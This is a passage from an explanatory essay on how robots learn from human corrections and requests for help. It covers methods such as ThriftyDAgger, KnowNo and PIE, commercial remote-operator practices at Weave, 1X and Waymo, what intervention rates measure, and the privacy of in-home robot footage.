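| LazyDAgger | Robot | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

People got fewer rings threaded when they gave the robots their full attention than when they played cards and answered ThriftyDAgger's requests. They also reported more mental strain and frustration when giving the robots their full attention than when using ThriftyDAgger or LazyDAgger. SafeDAgger was frustrating too, probably because it interrupted so often. Having robots ask for help is therefore an improvement only if they don't ask too often.

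These findings all come from a narrow range of people. Q-OIL's supervisors already knew how to teleoperate, Hoque and colleagues' participants were between 18 and 37, and Wang and colleagues recruited from a university community. This last group is the closest to a large sample of ordinary users, but they pushed the arm by hand, which is easier than driving it with a 3D mouse. If experienced operators make things worse in 30% of their takeovers, a first-time owner with the same controls will probably do no better.

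### Asking within a budget

ThriftyDAgger lets the supervisor say how often she is willing to be interrupted, and works out from that when to ask. It looks for two kinds of trouble:

- **Novelty** means that the robot is somewhere its training didn't cover. Like Kelly and colleagues, the researchers measure this by how much several copies of the policy, trained on different samples of the data, disagree.
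- **Risk** means that the robot will probably fail, even somewhere familiar. A value function estimates the discounted chance of success, and risk is 1 minus that estimate. Lining up a ring with a peg can be familiar and still go wrong.

Suppose the supervisor sets a budget of 1% of time steps and the robot has visited 10,000 situations. The robot ranks them by risk and sets a threshold that only the 100 riskiest exceed. It sets a threshold for novelty in the same way, and asks for help whenever a situation exceeds either threshold. It takes back control only when its own action is close to the supervisor's and the situation's risk is below the median, which keeps control from switching rapidly back and forth.

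The budget is only a target. It holds if new situations resemble the old ones in novelty and risk, but the policy keeps changing as it learns. The novelty and risk thresholds also each get the full 1% instead of splitting it. In the ring task, novelty triggered a request on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%, so the robot contacted the supervisor nearly twice as often as the budget suggests.

After training on the ring task, the robot succeeded alone in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for human-gated DAgger. Without either the novelty test or the risk test, it managed 49. It did ask for longer takeovers. Hoque and colleagues define a supervisor's burden as

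number of takeovers × (time lost in switching + length of a takeover).

Per attempt, ThriftyDAgger needed 0.88 takeovers and 43.6 steps of human control, while human-gated DAgger needed 1.49 takeovers and 20.3 steps. By this formula, ThriftyDAgger burdens the person less only if each switch takes more than about 38 steps of her time. A switch could plausibly take that long if she is writing a paper in another room, but this is unlikely if she is already holding the controls. The formula also leaves out the effort of watching the robot, which human-gated DAgger always requires.

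Later methods try to avoid uncertainty thresholds. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) shows that in simulated driving, a policy's uncertainty often doesn't match when a person would step in, and that a fixed threshold becomes outdated as the policy improves. In this method, the robot instead learns to imitate the person's decisions to intervene, so it may also copy the person's delay in intervening.

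*Reward-DAgger* (2026) uses a general-purpose model to estimate how far a task has progressed. The robot decides when to ask for help by tracking this estimate over a short and a long period. This trigger is meant to work with any policy and to need no new calibration for each task. Q-OIL's supervisors behaved similarly without being prompted, since they too reacted to a lack of progress.

### Asking with a guarantee

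A robot may move perfectly well and still not know what its owner meant. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, give the example of "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. Their system, KnowNo, decides whether to ask by a statistical method called conformal prediction:

1. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives its confidence in each.
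2. Beforehand, people label the right answer in about 400 example scenarios. For each one, the system records 1 minus the model's confidence in that right answer.
3. The owner chooses an acceptable failure rate ε. The system sorts the 400 recorded numbers and takes the one in position (400 + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up. Call it q.
4. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option in which the model has a confidence of at least 1 − q. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. If several are left, it asks her to choose.

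With ε = 0.15, q is the 341st smallest number. Suppose q is 0.8. The robot then keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.2. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal one 0.30, the robot keeps both and asks. If it gives them 0.85 and 0.10, the robot keeps only the plastic bowl and picks it up.

This works because the right answer had a confidence of at least 0.2 in 341 of the 400 examples. If new scenarios come from the same source as the examples, the right answer will also reach 0.2 in about 85% of them. Ren and colleagues use a slightly stricter cut-off, chosen so that 99% of random draws of examples would give a cut-off that achieves the chosen rate. For tasks with several steps, they calibrate on the model's lowest confidence in any correct step, so that the guarantee covers the whole task.

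The system can meet its target even when the model's confidence is inaccurate. With GPT-3.5, which favoured some answer letters over others, it did so by asking for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% with a better model.

The guarantee holds only if the new scenarios resemble the examples, the person answers correctly, the text given to the model describes the scene properly, and the robot can do what it chose. In an office kitchen, with a target of 85%, the robot chose a correct plan 87% of the time but completed the task only 76% of the time, because some movements failed. The guarantee is also an average, so a robot could meet it and still fail every time with metal bowls, if those were rare.

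A robot's requests for help can become tiresome too. An arm that sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes completed 74% of its tasks, against a target of 75%, but it asked for help at least once in 92% of all tasks. Without help it completed 38%. KnowNo lets an owner set how often the robot fails, and the robot then asks for as much help as it needs to meet that rate. With ThriftyDAgger, the owner instead sets roughly how often the robot asks, which leaves the failure rate unfixed.

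*CoFineLLM* (2025) keeps KnowNo's calibration but fine-tunes the language model planner to work better with it. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) applies conformal prediction to states that people have marked as errors, and calculates how much the guarantee weakens when conditions change. If 5% of a robot's errors are of a new kind, a 90% guarantee can fall to 85%. When people disagree about what is unsafe, the method can keep a separate warning region for each person instead of blending their judgements.

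None of this helps if the robot hasn't identified the choice it should ask about. KnowNo would ask the owner about the laptop only if the language model listed "carry the cup over the laptop" and "carry the cup around the laptop" as different steps. If the model lists only "bring the cup", KnowNo will treat that step as certain, so the robot won't ask and may still spill coffee on the laptop.

### People too busy to teach

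People doing a task with a robot, such as cooking, may be too busy to correct it. In Robohub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), the Yale researcher describes an experiment in which people played a video game alongside a small humanoid robot and could press a button to praise or criticize it. They gave little feedback because they were concentrating on the game. Her team had the robot remind them to give feedback. Reminders about being "a better team" drew no more feedback than reminders about the robot being a better teammate, but people felt their feedback was more useful.

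A robot can also learn from what people do anyway. *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents PIE, a method for a robot that passes ingredients to someone making a pizza. PIE assumes that the same weights describe both how the person likes to work and how they want the robot to work. If they add cheese before sauce, the robot should probably pass the cheese first.

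PIE treats each of her actions as a noisily rational choice. Pressing the "good" button means that the robot's action was better than its alternatives, and pressing the "bad" button means that some alternative was better. The robot then looks for the weights that best explain all this evidence. Six of the weights concern the order of ingredients, and two concern how many containers she wants on the table.

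In 100 simulated collaborations of ten pizzas each, the average error in the weights was 0.15 with both kinds of evidence, compared with 0.25 for buttons alone and 0.24 for actions alone. The results with 21 real people, who made three pizzas each, were much less clear:

| Evidence | Error in the weights | Robot actions that would conflict with the person's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Buttons only | 1.01 | 47% |
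| Her own actions only | 0.91 | 33% |
| Both | 0.85 | 36% |

The differences in error were not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and on conflicts, the person's actions alone did slightly better than the combination. The researchers calculated these results afterwards from recordings, so nobody worked with a robot that had learned from them. Sixteen of the 21 participants were students.

Assuming that the same weights apply to a person's actions and the robot's is convenient in the pizza example but risky in other tasks. The owner may carry her coffee over her laptop every morning because she trusts her grip, and still not want a robot to do it.

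Faces are harder to interpret than actions. Candon tells Robohub about a player who suddenly looked confused and upset after losing her first life in the game. An observer could easily have mistaken her expression for a complaint about the robot. A kitchen robot that learned from frowns would need to distinguish its owner's frowns at the robot from frowns at the recipe.

### Showing people what the robot has learned

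Most of these problems would be less severe if people knew what the robot had learned. If an owner could tell that the robot was sure of the route but unsure where to put the cup, they would know which part to correct.

Losey describes several ways a robot can show its uncertainty. His group wrapped soft air bags around a robot arm, so that a person guiding it by hand could feel them. The bags inflate when several copies of the policy predict different actions, the same sign of uncertainty that prompts ThriftyDAgger to call for help. A robot can also show its uncertainty through its movements. If it is uncertain how high to carry a cup, it can ask the owner to choose between two paths with an exaggerated difference in height. The group's studies suggest that displays on the robot work better for teaching than headsets, because the teacher is already looking at the robot or touching it.

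Choosing what a signal should mean is difficult, since what the robot needs to convey changes with every task. Losey's group has the robot adjust its signals to maximize

I = H(her actions) − H(her actions, given what the robot has learned),

where H measures how unpredictable something is. Suppose the robot is equally likely to be unsure about grasping the cup or about placing it. If she always teaches the part it is unsure of, the signal is worth 1 bit. If she teaches grasping whatever the robot signals, it is worth 0. The measure has a gap, though, because someone who misread the signal and always taught the part the robot already knew would also score 1 bit. It rewards signals that change her teaching, and she still has to change it in the right direction.

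Losey reports that his group's experiments generally support this kind of feedback, with gains in trust and mutual understanding. In its mathematical analysis, the group also identifies two cases where the feedback isn't worth the effort: when better teaching would hardly improve the robot's performance, and when the person can't understand the feedback.

There is less evidence that a robot's reports improve people's corrections than that they improve trust and understanding. In the rounds that people taught in Mirenzi and Admoni's study, for example, the robot's tailored reports did no better than a plain summary. A sentence such as "I'll keep drinks away from your laptop" may therefore give an owner most of the benefit, provided the robot can put what it has learned into words.

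## Corrections in commercial robots and whose intentions they teach

In the coffee example, the person who corrects the robot also owns it and lives with the result. Companies that deploy robots usually leave much of the correcting to paid staff in another building. These operators have never met the owner and follow their employer's instructions, so a robot that learns from them may not learn what the owner wants.

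### Who does the correcting

Weave, a start-up in the San Francisco Bay Area, runs laundry-folding robots in local businesses and takes orders for a home version called Isaac 0. According to eWeek's *Weave’s $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help*, a Weave specialist can take control remotely when the robot meets a difficult garment or makes a mistake it can't fix. The specialist watches through cameras on the robot's head and wrists, operates it for five to ten seconds and hands control back.

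Weave describes its experience in a post by Physical Intelligence (2026), whose π0.6 model it uses. The post doesn't say whether the robot calls for help or a specialist spots the trouble. It says that specialists step in to get "presentable final folds", which suggests that they decide when a fold is good enough. Weave's data also went into training the model, but the post doesn't say how much of it came from corrections. Ultra, a company with packing robots in warehouses, however, says in the same post that its operators' interventions become training data for the next model.

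The owner of NEO, a humanoid home robot from 1X, decides when to bring in an operator. Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025), in *NEO Home Robot*, say that an owner can schedule a "1X Expert" to guide the robot through any chore it doesn't know, and that NEO learns from the session. The expert drives the robot while wearing a virtual-reality headset. If the expert drives from the start, the session is closer to a demonstration than a takeover.

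Fortune (2025) notes that NEO did none of the tasks autonomously in a test with a Wall Street Journal reporter. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that NEO took two minutes to fold one garment in an early press test. According to 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026), the first robots off the production line were going mainly to the company's own staff, for testing at home. Customers were still waiting for their robots in November 2026, so for them these arrangements were only a plan.

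People in San Francisco can already hire a humanoid cleaner from another start-up, Tau Robotics, for an initial price of $30 an hour. It has cleaned more than 50 homes, according to Kurir's *Počelo je, snimci obilaze svet*, but remote operators control it most of the time and AI helps with only some of the work.

A driverless vehicle usually detects the problem itself, and the person only advises. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about the staff who help their vehicles remotely. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its specialists can offer suggestions but can't drive the trucks. Waymo's reply describes a similar system for its taxis. When a scene is ambiguous, the car sends a question to an agent, who answers within seconds, perhaps by suggesting a path around an obstacle. The car then decides whether to use the answer. In one example,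 a car waited to take a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it.

Waymo also has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but had never used it outside training. Tesla lets its operators drive a car as a last resort, at up to 10 miles an hour. Waymo logs and audits its agents' exchanges with the cars, but doesn't say in its letter whether it uses the agents' advice as training data.

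All the companies told Senator Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) casts doubt on this by citing a case from a federal investigation, in which a Waymo car relied on wrong information from a remote agent and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out. A car can check whether a suggested path would hit a cyclist it has detected. But if it requested help because it couldn't interpret the scene, it may have no good way to check the answer.

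### What an intervention rate measures

Physical Intelligence reports that adding Weave's data to π0.6's general training halved the number of times people had to step in per full load of laundry. The number of episodes in which the robot missed two or more grasps in a row fell by 42%. The versions with and without Weave's data were both later fine-tuned for the task.

Leaving aside needless interventions, the rate depends on two things:

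interventions per load = bad folds × share of bad folds that operators correct

Suppose a load contains 20 difficult garments. The robot folds half of them badly, and operators correct 80% of the bad folds. The intervention rate could then halve for three different reasons:

| What changes | Bad folds | Interventions | Bad folds the customer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| The robot fails half as often | 5 | 4 | 1 |
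| The load has half as many difficult garments | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Operators correct only 40% of bad folds | 10 | 4 | 6 |

The robot has improved only in the first of these changes. If operators correct less, perhaps because each now oversees more robots, the customer gets three times as many bad folds, but the published rate looks just as good.

Better skill probably explains at least part of Weave's result, because whether a robot misses a grasp doesn't depend much on an operator's standards. But the post doesn't say whether the two versions folded similar laundry or whether the specialists knew which version they were supervising. It also doesn't separate corrections from Weave's other data, so it can't show how much the corrections helped.

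Even if measured perfectly, a fall in interventions would be weak evidence of alignment with what customers want. A specialist who steps in only when a fold isn't presentable won't correct a neat fold that the customer dislikes, so the intervention rate could reach zero even if customers refolded all their towels at home.

The number of expert sessions can also fall for reasons other than the corrections. 1X expects to need fewer experts partly because of a model it introduced in January 2026, which draws on a huge amount of internet video. The robot generates a short video of how a task should look and turns it into movements. SMARTmania reports that it needs 12 seconds of computing to plan five seconds of movement. If this model improves, NEO could need fewer expert sessions without having learned anything about its owners.

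Companies also measure different things. Ultra reports 96.4% autonomy over a full shift. If that is a share of time, as in one of Weave's measures, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Weave also counts interventions per load. A robot that folds twice as fast and makes the same number of mistakes per load will need twice as many interventions per hour.

Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that all seven vehicle companies refused to tell Markey how often their remote staff step in, and that he has urged federal officials to investigate. Waymo argues that the number of requests reveals little about how well its cars drive, because the cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before an agent answers, and that the figures would help competitors. May Mobility, another of the seven, says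 that the lack of standard definitions makes such numbers misleading. These are fair warnings about comparing companies, but a company could publish its definitions along with its figures.

Waymo's staffing sets a rough upper limit on the help its cars get. About 70 agents are on duty at any time, or 11,760 hours a week, and the cars make more than 400,000 paid trips a week. Even if the agents were never idle, they could spend less than two minutes on the average trip. But an exchange usually lasts only seconds, so they could still handle several per trip. Even a low number of requests for help wouldn't show that the cars rarely need it, because an overconfident car would also request help less often.

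### Two ways to fold a towel

Suppose the owner keeps her towels on a narrow shelf and wants them folded in thirds. While she is at work, her robot fumbles a towel. A remote operator takes over and folds it in half, and the company adds the recording to the data for a model that all its customers share. That evening she refolds the towel in thirds, but nobody records her correction, which is the one that shows what she wants.

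Recording hers wouldn't be enough if the company mixed all the recordings together. If the towels are a metre long, and 70% of the recordings fold them at 50 centimetres while 30% make the first fold at 33, simple behaviour cloning would average the recordings and fold at about 45 centimetres, which nobody wants. A diffusion policy can represent both folds, but if the images don't show whose towel it is, the policy will choose hers only about three times in ten. Recap would also reinforce the wrong fold, because it labels everything an operator does during a takeover as good.

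A robot that infers a reward function has the same problem if it assumes that everyone shares one. Jeon and colleagues' method multiplies together the evidence from different corrections. Suppose each correction triples the odds in favour of the fold it shows. If two operators fold in half and the owner folds in thirds, the odds end up 3 to 1 in favour of folding in half, and the robot treats the owner's correction as a mistake.

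Giving each customer a separate copy of the model is one way to keep customers' preferences separate. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announces a service that lets developers upload their own data and fine-tune a shared model on it. This could keep one laundry company's folding style out of another's robots. But these customers are businesses, and each may serve thousands of homes. A business would need a copy for each home to keep their preferences separate, and a single household might supply only a dozen corrections about towels to train its copy.

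It is cheaper to keep one model and send it a standing instruction, such as "fold towels in thirds", with every load. Ultra says that π0.6 follows instructions better than its predecessor, which helps the same model handle more variations in customers' workflows. π0.7 could follow instructions that contradicted its training data. A standing instruction works best if the company labels its recordings by type of fold, so that the model learns what "in thirds" looks like. The owner must also be able to put her preference into words.

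The company could instead share the features across households and give each household its own weights, so each home would add only a few numbers to the common system. Most methods that learn a reward function from corrections already estimate one person's weights. The method mentioned earlier in connection with conformal prediction does something similar for safety by keeping a separate warning region for each person.

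The hard part is deciding which lessons to share. A single takeover contains both skills that every customer's robot could use, such as how to grip a slippery corner, and preferences that belong to one home, such as where to put the fold.

BEE, which follows a correction closely only where people are consistent, would get this wrong if it learned from all the homes together. People in different homes would grip the corner in much the same way but fold in different places, so BEE would treat the fold as a detail that the robot may vary. A company could instead look for anything that varies between homes but stays the same within each one, since that is probably a preference. This would need testing, and one weakness is that an operator's habits will look like the owner's preferences if the same operator always helps the same home.

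Owners should not get their way in every conflict. According to SMARTmania, 1X initially blocks NEO from cooking, and Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* says the robot can't pick up hot, sharp or overly heavy things. An owner who wants it to carve a roast will have to accept the company's limit, which also protects her guests. An operator's personal taste in towels should carry less weight than a safety limit like this.

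Showing the operator the owner's instructions before the takeover would prevent many of these conflicts, provided the operator has time to follow them. Waymo judges its agents partly on how quickly they handle each request. A laundry operator working under a similar rule would have a reason to use the quickest fold, and the model would learn that fold. According to SMARTmania, NEO's owner will also be able to put on a headset and drive the robot herself. That would record her own way of folding, although she may drive the robot less skilfully than the expert.

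### What the operator sees

To correct a robot in somebody's home, an operator has to see part of the home. Weave's specialists see whatever is in front of the robot's cameras, although New Atlas notes that the company says it collects no audio. NEO's operators look through a pair of wide-angle cameras at about adult eye level, and BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* says they can also hear what the robot hears.

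SMARTmania lists the safeguards that 1X promises and points out what some of them leave exposed:

- The owner schedules each session and lets the expert in by voice or phone.
- Light rings where the robot's ears would be change colour while an expert is connected.
- The system blurs people, but not the letters on the table or the dishes in the sink.
- The owner can mark rooms that the robot may not enter, such as the bathroom. The robot then can't clean those rooms by itself either.
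- The owner can stop 1X from using her data to improve the robot, and the robot will still work.

In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025), 1X also says that it doesn't sell the data or use it to build profiles of people. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), dated the day before NEO's launch, covers the company's website and orders but doesn't mention footage from robots.

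The company has a strong interest in getting that footage. Its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, says in Ynetnews' *NEO*, "If we don’t have your data, we can’t improve the product". According to Road to VR, he sees privacy as a sliding scale, where the robot works better the more data its owner gives up.

An owner who changes her mind may be unable to undo the training. Kathleen McGee, a privacy lawyer interviewed by TechRadar, says that training a model on someone's sensitive data is "virtually impossible to completely unwind". She adds that outsiders can also get stored data through a search warrant or a break-in.

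Consent and contracts don't always prevent leaks. In 2020, development versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum took pictures in the homes of testers who had agreed to the data collection. Contract workers in Venezuela labelled the pictures to train AI, and some shared images, including one of a woman on the toilet, in closed social media groups. SMARTmania reports that iRobot and the labelling company both called this a breach of contract.

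Opting out protects the owner's privacy but leaves her preferences out of the shared model, which then learns only from people willing to be recorded. A standing instruction such as "Fold towels in thirds" would let her teach the robot something while giving the company only one fact about her. A recording of somebody folding the towel may also show the letters on her table.
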